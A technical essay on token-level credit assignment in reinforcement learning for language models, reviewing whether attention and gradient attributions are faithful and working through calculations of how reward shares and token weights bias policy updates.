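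The DATC experiments presumably also had to rescale the reward, because P2T adds its token reward directly to the advantage, and a raw score of around 11 would swamp an advantage of around 1. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* recommends a smaller weight on the token reward when the reward model is less reliable. It is unclear whether the DATC experiments did this.

The tables give the spread between runs only for DATC. The human evaluation used checkpoints from three training seeds for every method, so the same figures are presumably available for GRPO, P2T and RED. DATC's 12-point lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval is about eleven times the standard deviation of DATC's own runs, and would probably remain after accounting for the spread in the other methods. The differences of about one point between P2T and GRPO could easily change sign.

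## Do attention and gradient scores find the tokens a model relies on?

Training results are indirect evidence about an attribution, because a policy's final score also depends on the size of the updates, the baseline and chance. A more direct check is to change the text and see whether the scoring model responds as the attribution predicts. An attribution that passes this check is faithful to the model.

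Faithful attributions can still credit the wrong tokens if the scoring model rewards the wrong things. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to a solution's score for a correct calculation and 0.3 for the phrase "let me verify", although the solution verifies nothing. A faithful attribution gives the phrase 0.3. Training with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same credit, would also reinforce the phrase because it raises the score, so splitting the reward mainly affects how fast this happens. If the phrase doesn't affect the score but the attribution still gives it 0.3, only the attribution is wrong, and under GRPO the phrase's credit would average out to zero.

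The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical test they could think of separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method or from the effects of unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Ordinary reward models probably fail the second condition when tokens are missing, because they learn from complete responses.

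### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied classifiers and question-answering models with a single attention layer, mostly LSTMs that read the text in both directions. They compared each word's attention weight with the size of its gradient and with the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Ranges in the table cover the two classes in a dataset.

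| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.27–0.32 | 0.60–0.61 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Sports newsgroups | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Two-fact questions (bAbI) | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.34 means that the rankings agree on about two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Agreement was much better for the models in the last column, where the vector at each position contains information about only one word. An LSTM's vectors also contain information about the surrounding words. So do the vectors in the last layer of a reward model, which is the layer Attention Based Credit takes its weights from.

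Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights often changed the output very little, even when one word had most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that attention does not show which words were responsible for a prediction.

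Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but disputed the replacement experiments. Some tasks hardly need attention. On the sports newsgroups, giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934, so shuffling the weights there would be expected to make little difference. The alternative weights also came from a separate search for each text, not from a model that had learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train whole models that imitated the original predictions with different attention, but the weights differed less than in the earlier experiments.

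A further test used the weights to guide a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On IMDB, this classifier scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the weights from the imitating models. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful. On one of the four datasets, however, the imitating models' weights worked just as well.

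For reward redistribution, the correlations matter more than the alternative weights, because Attention Based Credit uses the weights that the reward model computed. Those weights are probably informative, but they correlate too weakly with the effect of deleting a token to justify using them as exact shares of a reward.

Work on current language models has similar findings. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word. The average attention on that word in the instruction was 1.1% when the model used the word anyway and 1.2% when it avoided it, and the attention on "Do not" was 0.6% in both cases. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that attention carries no information about whether a piece of text raises or lowers the output.

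Averaging over attention heads may be part of the problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a weight for each head from the measured effects of removing text. Their attributions are about as good as those computed by removing text many times, and take much less compute. Fitting head weights for a reward model in the same way would give Attention Based Credit a better starting point than a plain average.

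### Saturated gradients

Gradients have a direct link to the output, but they measure only small changes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1.

Integrated gradients, the method they propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies by the distance:

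IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In general, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In text, x could be the number of times a response states a fact that the judge requires, where repeating the fact adds nothing to the score. Suppose a response states the fact twice and also contains "of course", which adds 0.01 to the score. The table shows the attributions and the shares computed from them, either by a softmax, as in Grad2Reward (here with a temperature of 1), or from absolute values, as in the revised P2T.

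| Part of the response | Gradient × input | Softmax share | Absolute share | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Fact, repeated | 0 | 33% | 0% | 0.5 |
| "of course" | 0.01 | 34% | 100% | 0.01 |

The softmax spreads the credit almost evenly, which is uninformative but fairly harmless. Absolute shares give all of it to the filler. Real networks are seldom completely flat, but the example shows that how we convert attributions into shares can determine how much damage a saturated gradient does.

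*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the straight line integrated gradients follows between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no real token, and that other paths produce different scores. Completeness also allows more than one way to divide the total. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, the total is 1. Integrated gradients gives all of it to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

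### Randomization tests

A faithful attribution should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers by replacing the learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and separately by training a second model on randomly shuffled labels. They then compared the new attributions with the original ones.

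Plain gradients passed both tests because they changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because it barely changed when the researchers randomized the parameters. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results: their signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar because the pixel values dominated the product. In some pictures, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network.

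This problem could also affect OAR-G and GRAIL, which multiply gradients by embeddings and discard the sign. Tokens with large embeddings might score highly even under an untrained model. Text embeddings may behave differently from pixels, so the test would have to be repeated on text, for example by randomizing the top layers and checking whether the same tokens still rank highest. Failing the test would not be conclusive, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version.

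### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The theorem concerns using only a feature's attribution to infer how the model behaves near the present input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. In the worst case over possible models, no rule for making this inference does better than random guessing. If a rule is correct at least 80% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is correct at most 20% of the time for some models whose output falls.

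An example with a single feature x shows why. Two models both output 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the present value, x = 2. The first model's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, but increasing x further raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous inputs and say that it extends to discrete inputs with many values.

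The problem appears on average as well as in worst cases, which might be rare. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time under the analysis's conditions. In experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on tabular data and images. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data but not on images.

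The theorem shows that adding up correctly is no evidence that an attribution predicts the effect of a small change. It doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong for any particular reward model, and it doesn't cover what happens when a token changes to the baseline itself. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question matters and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For token credit, this would mean replacing a token with others the policy might have written and scoring the results.

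*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two reward models are equally accurate, but one relies on "therefore" and the other on the correct result that usually follows it. A faithful ranking must differ between the two models, so different tokens would receive credit.

### Deletion tests on large language models

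*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models that classified text. It kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. It compared this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the attribution beat, so 50% is chance. The win rates below are averages over the seven models.

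| Attribution | Short reviews (SST-2) | Long reviews (IMDB) | Inference (e-SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 57 | 69 | 73 | 56 |
| Gradient | 47 | 65 | 59 | 49 |

Attention did better than gradients on all four tasks, which is surprising after the 2019 dispute. Of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution, 18 had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Half of the 18 were within five points of chance, so "worse than random" overstates some of these results. But Basu and Chakraborty also describe a consistent error in the cases below 50%, where the gradient often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest and ignored the words that mattered. In one review, it highlighted "a" and "movie", while attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive".

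The result also depends on whether the other tokens are deleted or replaced. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with words from unrelated texts instead of deleting them, the win rate for attention on the inference task fell from 86% to 43% in Llama 3.2 but stayed at 77% in Qwen 2.5. Agreement between the two versions is therefore much better evidence than a high score in either one alone.

Such tests need random selections for comparison because removing any large part of a text tends to change the output. Dong and colleagues included them when they hid tokens in mathematical solutions, which makes their result for FlowTracer more convincing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes removing the top tokens and keeping only the top tokens as common tests of faithfulness, and notes that the two are not equivalent. In the response that states a fact twice, an attribution that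 selects one of the statements fails the first test, because removing that statement changes nothing, but passes the second, because keeping only that statement preserves almost the whole score.

Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between faithfulness and agreement with the words that people had marked as important. This weakens the evidence from the study in which people called 97% of RED's token rewards reasonable, because a reward can look sensible to a reader without matching what the reward model used.

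Longer pieces of text seem easier to attribute reliably. *Surrogate Fidelity* measures how well one model's attributions match another's when researchers delete parts of the input. Median agreement was 0.45 for sentences but only 0.17 for single words. The gap was just as large for openly available models with deterministic outputs, so random variation in the answers does not explain it. Two equally good judges might therefore agree on which sentence deserves credit but disagree on which token does.

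Attribution methods also have trouble locating missing content. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at finding inserted sentiment but only 0.52 and 0.51 at locating deletions. If a medical answer gets a low score because it omits a warning, a method that divides that score among the words in the answer may have a similar problem.

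### Reward models and judges

There seem to be no comparable tests on reward models and judges, which are the models that matter most here. The evidence from classifiers may not carry over, because a reward model processes much longer text and computes its score from the last position.

Several of the attributions used in training favour particular positions, such as the last token or the beginning of the reasoning. This may be faithful, since the score may depend on the last token. But credit for that token is of little use in judging the policy's choices, because almost every response ends with some punctuation. A bias towards sentence openings such as "So" or "The" would be more serious, because the policy chooses among them all the time. In the classifier experiments, that bias was also unfaithful, since the favoured words preserved the prediction less well than random ones.

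A useful first test would be to replace single tokens in a few hundred responses with alternatives from the policy, then compare the change in the reward model's score with the change each attribution predicts. Sorting the errors by position and token type would show whether they average out or consistently favour the same tokens. With 300 responses of 200 tokens and one alternative per token, the test requires 60,000 extra scores, but only once for each reward model.

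## How attribution errors enter the update: the cases compared

An attribution error affects a policy only through the updates it produces. An error of the same size on a token can slow learning under one method but keep making a useless token more likely under another. The outcome depends mainly on how the method turns the attribution into credit and on whether later tokens can still change that credit.

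| Method | Source of the attribution | Negative credit in a good response? | What it conserves | Depends on later tokens? | Enters as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Changes in an LSTM's predicted return | Yes | Total reward | No, unless it spreads the final correction | Reward |
| ABC | Reward model's attention | No | Total reward | Yes | Reward |
| RED | Changes in the reward model's prefix score | Yes | Total reward minus the prompt's score | No | Reward |
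| PRIME | Log ratio of a trained model to a reference model | Yes | Nothing (adds to the outcome reward) | No | Reward |
| SCAR | Shapley values of the reward model's score | Yes | Total reward | Yes | Reward |
| SHAP and LIME shares | Removing tokens, then a softmax | No | Total reward | Yes | Reward |
| Grad2Reward | Gradient of a judge's verdict | Only from a negative criterion | Total reward | Yes | Reward |
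| P2T | Gradient of a process reward model | Only in a step with a negative score | Nothing (adds to the advantage) | Yes, within the step | Reward for that token alone |
| FlowTracer | Policy's attention | No | Sign of the advantage | Yes | Weight |
| OAR | Effect on the answer's probabilities | No | Sign and average | Yes | Weight |
| GRAIL | Gradient of the answer's log-probability | No | Sign | Yes | Weight |
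| CSCR | Token's reaction to praise or criticism in the prompt | No | Sign and average | Only through the average | Weight |
| DATC | Reward model's gradient along the update direction | No | Sign and average | Yes | Weight |

Three elementary calculations show what these differences do. They are not published results. They use only the policy-gradient formula, look at one prefix at a time, and leave out clipping and the division by a group's standard deviation. If the policy picks token a with probability p(a), and a's credit averages C(a) over everything that may follow, then the average push on a's logit is

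p(a) [C(a) − C̄],

where C̄ is the average credit over all candidates for that position. A token becomes more likely when its average credit is above C̄. An error that changes every candidate's credit by the same amount therefore has no effect on average, while an error that favours one candidate does.

### Elementary calculation: wrong prefix scores

RED and RUDDER reward each token with the change in a predicted score. Let g(t) be the prediction after t tokens, and let the prediction for the finished response equal its actual score R. The rewards from token t onwards then add up to

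[g(t) − g(t−1)] + [g(t+1) − g(t)] + … + [R − g(T−1)] = R − g(t−1).

As in potential-based shaping, only g(t−1) is left, and it acts as a baseline, so even a very wrong value adds no bias.

But it can add a lot of noise. Suppose the model chooses x or y with equal probability, and the response scores 1 after x and 0 after y. The push on x's logit is 0.5 × (1 − g) when the model picks x and 0.5 × g when it picks y, which averages 0.25 for any g. With g = 0.5, every sample gives exactly 0.25. With g = 2.5, each sample gives −0.75 or +1.25, and it takes about 1,600 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the average.

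The least noisy baseline can differ from a perfect prediction of the score. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the best constant baseline for a prompt weights each response's reward by the squared length of its gradient. Longer responses have larger gradients and often higher rewards, so Han and Hu expect this baseline to be higher than the average reward.

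Bias returns when the algorithm uses the stepwise reward alone. If e(t) is the error in the prediction after t tokens, the credit is the true advantage plus e(t) − e(t−1). The earlier error, e(t−1), is still a baseline, but e(t) can depend on which token the model chose. If the predictor overrates y by 0.4 and is correct about x, y's average push is 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.10 too high.

PPO's λ puts most methods between these two cases. If the value network doesn't correct the error and the prediction is right again after n tokens, the extra credit is 0.4 × (1 − λⁿ).

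| How long the error lasts | Extra credit, λ = 0 | Extra credit, λ = 0.95 | Extra credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 tokens | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 50 tokens | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0 |

A setting of 0.95 therefore protects well against an error that the next word corrects, as in "not bad", but hardly protects at all if a phrase such as "let me verify" raises the prediction for the rest of a paragraph. A value network can learn to cancel such errors, but only if it is accurate at the positions where the reward model is wrong.

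The calculation also helps show where bias can enter PRIME. PRIME's credit reduces to the checked outcome plus the sum of all the implicit rewards, minus a baseline that depends only on the prefix. Dividing that sum among tokens adds no bias when the algorithm adds up all later rewards, but the sum can add bias because it is an extra reward that may favour the wrong responses.

### Elementary calculation: shares of a finished response

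ABC, SCAR and Grad2Reward compute each token's share of the reward after the model has finished the response. Suppose a response has two tokens and always scores 1. The last token is x or y with equal probability. If it is x, the attribution gives 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to x. If it is y, the attribution gives 0.2 to the first token and 0.8 to y.

| Last token | Score | Earlier token's share | Reward-to-go of the last token |
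|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| y | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average credit is 0.5, so the average push on y's logit is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15, although y does not increase the reward. This is an expected value, so more data will not reduce it. If every update used this average push and a step size of 0.1, y's probability would rise from 50% to 90% in about 110 updates.

The same shares can outweigh a real difference in quality. If responses ending in x score 1 and those ending in y score s, x gets a credit of 0.2 and y gets 0.8s. The update favours y whenever s is above 0.25, even if y cuts the score to 0.3.

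A value network does not help, because at best it predicts the average remaining reward at this position, which is the same for both candidates. Mixing in the ordinary final reward reduces the push in proportion to the weight left on the redistributed reward, to 0.075 at a weight of 0.5 and to 0.12 at SCAR's setting of 0.8. Only turning off the redistribution removes the push completely.

P2T avoids this problem because it does not add up later rewards, but its bonus can favour a token directly. In the earlier example, "Therefore" received 0.88 and "So" 0.82 for a step of the same quality. If the two words are equally likely, "Therefore" gets a push of 0.015, a tenth of the push in the two-token example. The push is always in the same direction, so small bonuses slow the drift but do not stop it.

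How far such a push changes a real model depends on whether the attribution favours the same tokens in different contexts, because the model uses the same parameters for every prefix. The pushes add up if the attribution consistently favours line breaks or sentence openings, but much of the push may cancel if it favours y after half the prefixes and x after the other half.

### What return equivalence guarantees

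In the two-token example, the rewards add up to 1 for both responses, so redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged and RUDDER's Theorem 1 applies. The exact gradient of that expected return is also unchanged, and it is zero at the choice between x and y. The push of 0.15 comes from how the algorithm estimates the gradient.

Here the last token affects the earlier token's reward, which is 0.8 if x follows and 0.2 if y follows. Reward-to-go leaves that reward out of the last token's credit, on the assumption that the last token cannot affect it. Including it would add 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15 to the push on y, which cancels the error exactly. But every token's credit would then be the full return of 1, as in ordinary training with a single final score, and the redistribution would have no effect.

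Return equivalence alone therefore guarantees the right average update only for an estimator that ignores how the reward was split. An estimator that uses the split needs more:

- With full reward-to-go, each token's reward has to be fixed once the model has written that token. RED meets this condition, while ABC, SCAR, Grad2Reward and the SHAP and LIME shares do not.
- With the stepwise reward alone, the expected later rewards also have to be the same for every candidate. RUDDER's optimal redistribution meets this condition because its expected later rewards are zero.

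For some estimators, a non-optimal redistribution therefore does not ensure correct learning, contrary to the claim by Arjona-Medina and colleagues. In the example with s = 0.3, always choosing x is the best policy under both the original and the redistributed rewards, but the average update moves the policy away from x.

### Elementary calculation: token weights

Weighting methods don't change the reward, so none of the previous conditions applies to them. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and a good start has raised its chance to 80%. The next token is x or y with equal probability, and the choice doesn't affect that chance. Under shared credit, responses with this start have an average advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A weighting method gives x a weight of 0.5 and y a weight of 1.5.

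| Next token | Average advantage | Weight | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The average push on y is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.10, whereas it would be zero if both weights were equal. As with shares, this push can outweigh a real difference between x and y. If x led to success 90% of the time and y 70%, their average advantages would be 0.5 and 0.3, but their credits would be 0.25 and 0.45, so y would still gain probability. With these weights, the update favours x only if x is more than 40 percentage points better.

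The 0.4 is the difference V(sₜ) − V(s₀). It only adds noise under GRPO's shared credit, but becomes a bias once the weights differ between candidates.

After a poor start, the difference is negative and the push reverses. V(sₜ) averages to V(s₀) over all the starts that the policy produces, so the pushes on a word can cancel if the word is equally common after good and bad starts and has the same weight after both. A word such as "Therefore" may be more common after a good start, and then the pushes cancel only partly. DATC's weights also change with the sign of the advantage, so a push in one direction can build up.

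Many weighting methods keep a response's average advantage and its sign. *Enhancing Multimodal RLVR with Pairwise Token Contrast and Adaptive Trajectory Confidence* (2026) states these as guarantees about the coefficients, before policy optimization. The guarantees are correct, but they concern the tokens within one response, while the push depends on the weights of alternative tokens in different responses. Limiting the range of the weights helps more. That paper uses bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 before normalizing the weights, and with those bounds the push in the example would be at most about 0.04. With DATC's limits of 0.25 and 4, it could reach 0.375.

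### Weights that depend only on the prefix

If x and y have the same weight w, their credits are both multiplied by w, and so is the push. The weight then changes the size of the expected update at that prefix but not its direction. It can still change the direction of the overall parameter update, because all prefixes share parameters and some are now weighted more heavily than others. This effect is milder, much like training more often on some problems than on others.

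The policy's uncertainty at a position, usually measured by entropy, is such a weight. Entropy is a sum over all candidates, so it is fixed before the model chooses one. The probability of the chosen token depends on the choice, even though both numbers are available at sampling. *ARCA* builds its weights from quantities the policy already produces during generation. This saves computation, but it rules out drift only if those quantities are the same for every candidate.

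Dividing by the average weight of a response makes the result for each token depend on later tokens again. In a long response, a single token's own weight hardly changes the average, but the token can lead to a continuation with very different weights.

Li and colleagues describe another way to use entropy, which adds a bonus to the advantage instead of multiplying it. They object that the bonus changes a response's total advantage and makes the size of the update vary between responses. But as long as the bonus depends only on entropy, it is a baseline and adds nothing to the average update. The rule caps the bonus at a fraction of the advantage's size, and where the cap applies, the bonus depends on the outcome and can bias the update.

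*GRPO-λ* (2025) weights tokens by position, and the weights decay exponentially towards the start of the response. A token's weight would depend only on the prefix if the method counted from the start, but if it counts from the end, the weight depends on how much text follows. In that case, after a good start, a token that leads to a shorter ending gets more credit for the same answer.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

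A weight can cause drift even when the average advantage is zero. Suppose x and y each lead to success half the time, with an advantage of +0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure. Token x always has a weight of 1, while y has a weight of 1.5 in successful responses and 0.5 in failed ones. The average credit is 0 for x and 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25 for y, so y's logit gets a push of about 0.06. This happens because the weights depend on the outcome and count y's successes more heavily than its failures.

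Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, acknowledge that weights can break the baseline argument. Their method trains on one response per prompt. After finishing the response, the model predicts each token twice, once from the prefix alone and once with the rest of the response and the checker's verdict also in view. The token's weight is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions, a measure of how much they differ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For example, if two possible tokens each had a probability of 50% at first, but 90% and 10% in hindsight, the weight is about 0.15.

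Chen and colleagues multiply this weight by the response's reward minus the average reward of all earlier responses. They prove that this average is a valid baseline when no weights are used, but they say that its contribution may not average to zero once weights are added, so the method optimizes a "weighted surrogate" instead of the expected reward.

The drift could be larger here than under GRPO because the baseline is the same for every problem. If the running average is 0.5, the average advantage from the first token on is +0.4 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and −0.4 for one it solves 10% of the time. Heavily weighted tokens would then become more likely on easy problems and less likely on hard ones, whether or not they help.

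Training with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did not break down. In 100 steps, the method's best mathematics score was 65.7, against 63.1 for GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and training was 1.21 times as fast. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the method scored 62.5 against GRPO's 65.3 and was 2.3 times as fast. Each result comes from a single training run, and Chen and colleagues took the best of four checkpoints. They did not do a matched run with all weights set to 1, which they note would test the token weighting. Any drift could therefore have been small, or other features of the method could have made up for it.

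### When a baseline may use the future

Credit can depend on later events without being biased. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a girl who plays football badly but wins because a teammate she has just met is very good. Ordinary policy gradients would reinforce her mistakes. If the baseline takes the teammate's skill into account, it predicts the win, and her play gets almost no credit for it. Using the teammate's skill adds no bias, even though nobody knew it beforehand, because the girl's actions did not affect it.

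More generally, the paper's Theorem 2 shows that a baseline can use information Φ from later in the episode without adding bias if Φ is independent of the action, given the state in which the agent chose it. The resulting advantage estimate is then no noisier than one based on the state alone.

The shares in the two-token example fail this test. The last token's credit is the score minus the earlier token's share, so that share acts as a baseline. It is 0.8 after x and 0.2 after y, so the choice can be inferred exactly from it. The weights also fail. Multiplying an advantage A by w is the same as subtracting a baseline of (1 − w)A, which depends on the chosen token if w does. If w depends only on the prefix, this baseline still depends on the outcome and the update is biased, but only in scale.

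Theorem 1 in the same paper allows any Φ, provided that the algorithm multiplies the baseline by

π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ),

the token's original probability divided by its probability in hindsight. Suppose the earlier share is only a partial clue. It is 0.8 in three quarters of the responses with x and one quarter of those with y, and 0.2 in the rest. Subtracting it directly pushes y's logit by 0.075. With the correction, the algorithm subtracts 0.5 on average for either token, and the push disappears. The correction is not available in the original example, where a share of 0.2 means that x had no chance of being the last token.

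The hindsight probability is hard to obtain. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) explains that for language models, a precise estimate requires either new continuations for alternative tokens or an additional model that predicts tokens from outcomes. Anyone who generates new continuations can also use them to estimate the token's advantage directly.

Some later information is independent of the present token, such as the other responses that GRPO samples for the same prompt and the random numbers that the sampler uses to pick later tokens. The later tokens themselves are not independent, because they depend on what the model has already written. A text environment adds no randomness of its own, so it provides less independent information than a football match does.

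### Removing the drift from weights

A separate baseline for each prefix would remove the drift caused by weights that depend only on the prefix and the chosen token. In the example with weights 0.5 and 1.5, subtracting 0.8 instead of 0.4 makes the average advantage zero for both tokens, so the weights no longer affect the average update. This requires an accurate value estimate for every prefix, which GRPO avoids learning.

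Score centering achieves the same without a value network. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) developed it for a different problem in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. Large training systems often use one program to generate text and another to compute gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The log-probability gradient then doesn't average to zero over the tokens the generator samples. Score centering calculates this average for each prefix and subtracts it.

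For the weights 0.5 and 1.5, the weighted gradient for y's logit is +0.75 when the model picks y and −0.25 when it picks x, an average of 0.25. Multiplying this by the average advantage of 0.4 gives the drift of 0.10. After centering, the two values are +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero, so there is no drift.

Han and Hu's Proposition 15 covers the general case for weights that are truncated or clipped ratios of the two programs' token probabilities. With GRPO's group average as the baseline, the estimate contains an extra term, the covariance between the reward and the summed average gradients. The group average would remove this term if one weight applied to the whole response, but it does not when each token has its own weight, because the sum then differs from response to response.

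Centering could also work for attribution weights, but it needs the weight that every unchosen candidate would have received. For CSCR, each candidate's sensitivity should be available without further runs, because the model already predicts the whole vocabulary with praise and with criticism in the prompt. OAR would have to score a response for each alternative token, and a realistic response would also need a new continuation after that token. Even with all these weights, centering doesn't help when the weight depends on the outcome.

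### Evidence from trained models

No study appears to have measured the drift that attribution shares or weights cause in a trained language model. The collapses in the CSCR and DATC experiments came from deliberately altered credit, and neither experiment compared each token's average credit with the token's effect on the score.

The closest measurements concern the mismatch between the generating and training programs. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the drift this mismatch causes at a single prefix and finds that it depends on the advantages only through their mean, as in the calculation for weights. The usual correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probabilities under the two programs. This removes the drift, but cutting off large ratios brings part of it back.

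For example, suppose a token has a probability of 0.3 in the training program and 0.1 in the generator, and only one other token is possible. The correct ratio is 3. If the system caps it at 2, an average advantage of 0.4 gives the token an average push of −0.028, regardless of the token's quality. The capped ratio is a token weight, like those in OAR and GRAIL, so the mathematical parallel is close.

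*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) provides some evidence that such errors affect final results. Marek and Ryabinin estimate the average gradient from the 128 most likely tokens and a rough model of the rest, which leaves a small bias. *Regularized Score Centering* instead uses a few extra tokens drawn at random from the generator's probabilities, which gives an unbiased but noisier estimate. Every tested version of the random estimate ended training with a higher score than the biased one. This suggests that the bias did more harm than the added noise, although the bias from a wrong attribution could be much larger or smaller.

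One could measure attribution errors directly by stopping training at a checkpoint, choosing 100 prefixes where the policy gives two particular words substantial probability, and generating 64 continuations after each word. This would take 12,800 responses, no more than Chen and colleagues' GRPO run with a four-billion-parameter model generated in its 100 steps. If the scores are 1 or 0, the average difference in score between the two words would have a standard error of less than 0.01. Computing the method's credit for the same responses would show whether one word receives more credit than its effect on the score justifies. Repeating the comparison for sentence openings, punctuation and digits would show which kinds of token the method gives too much credit.
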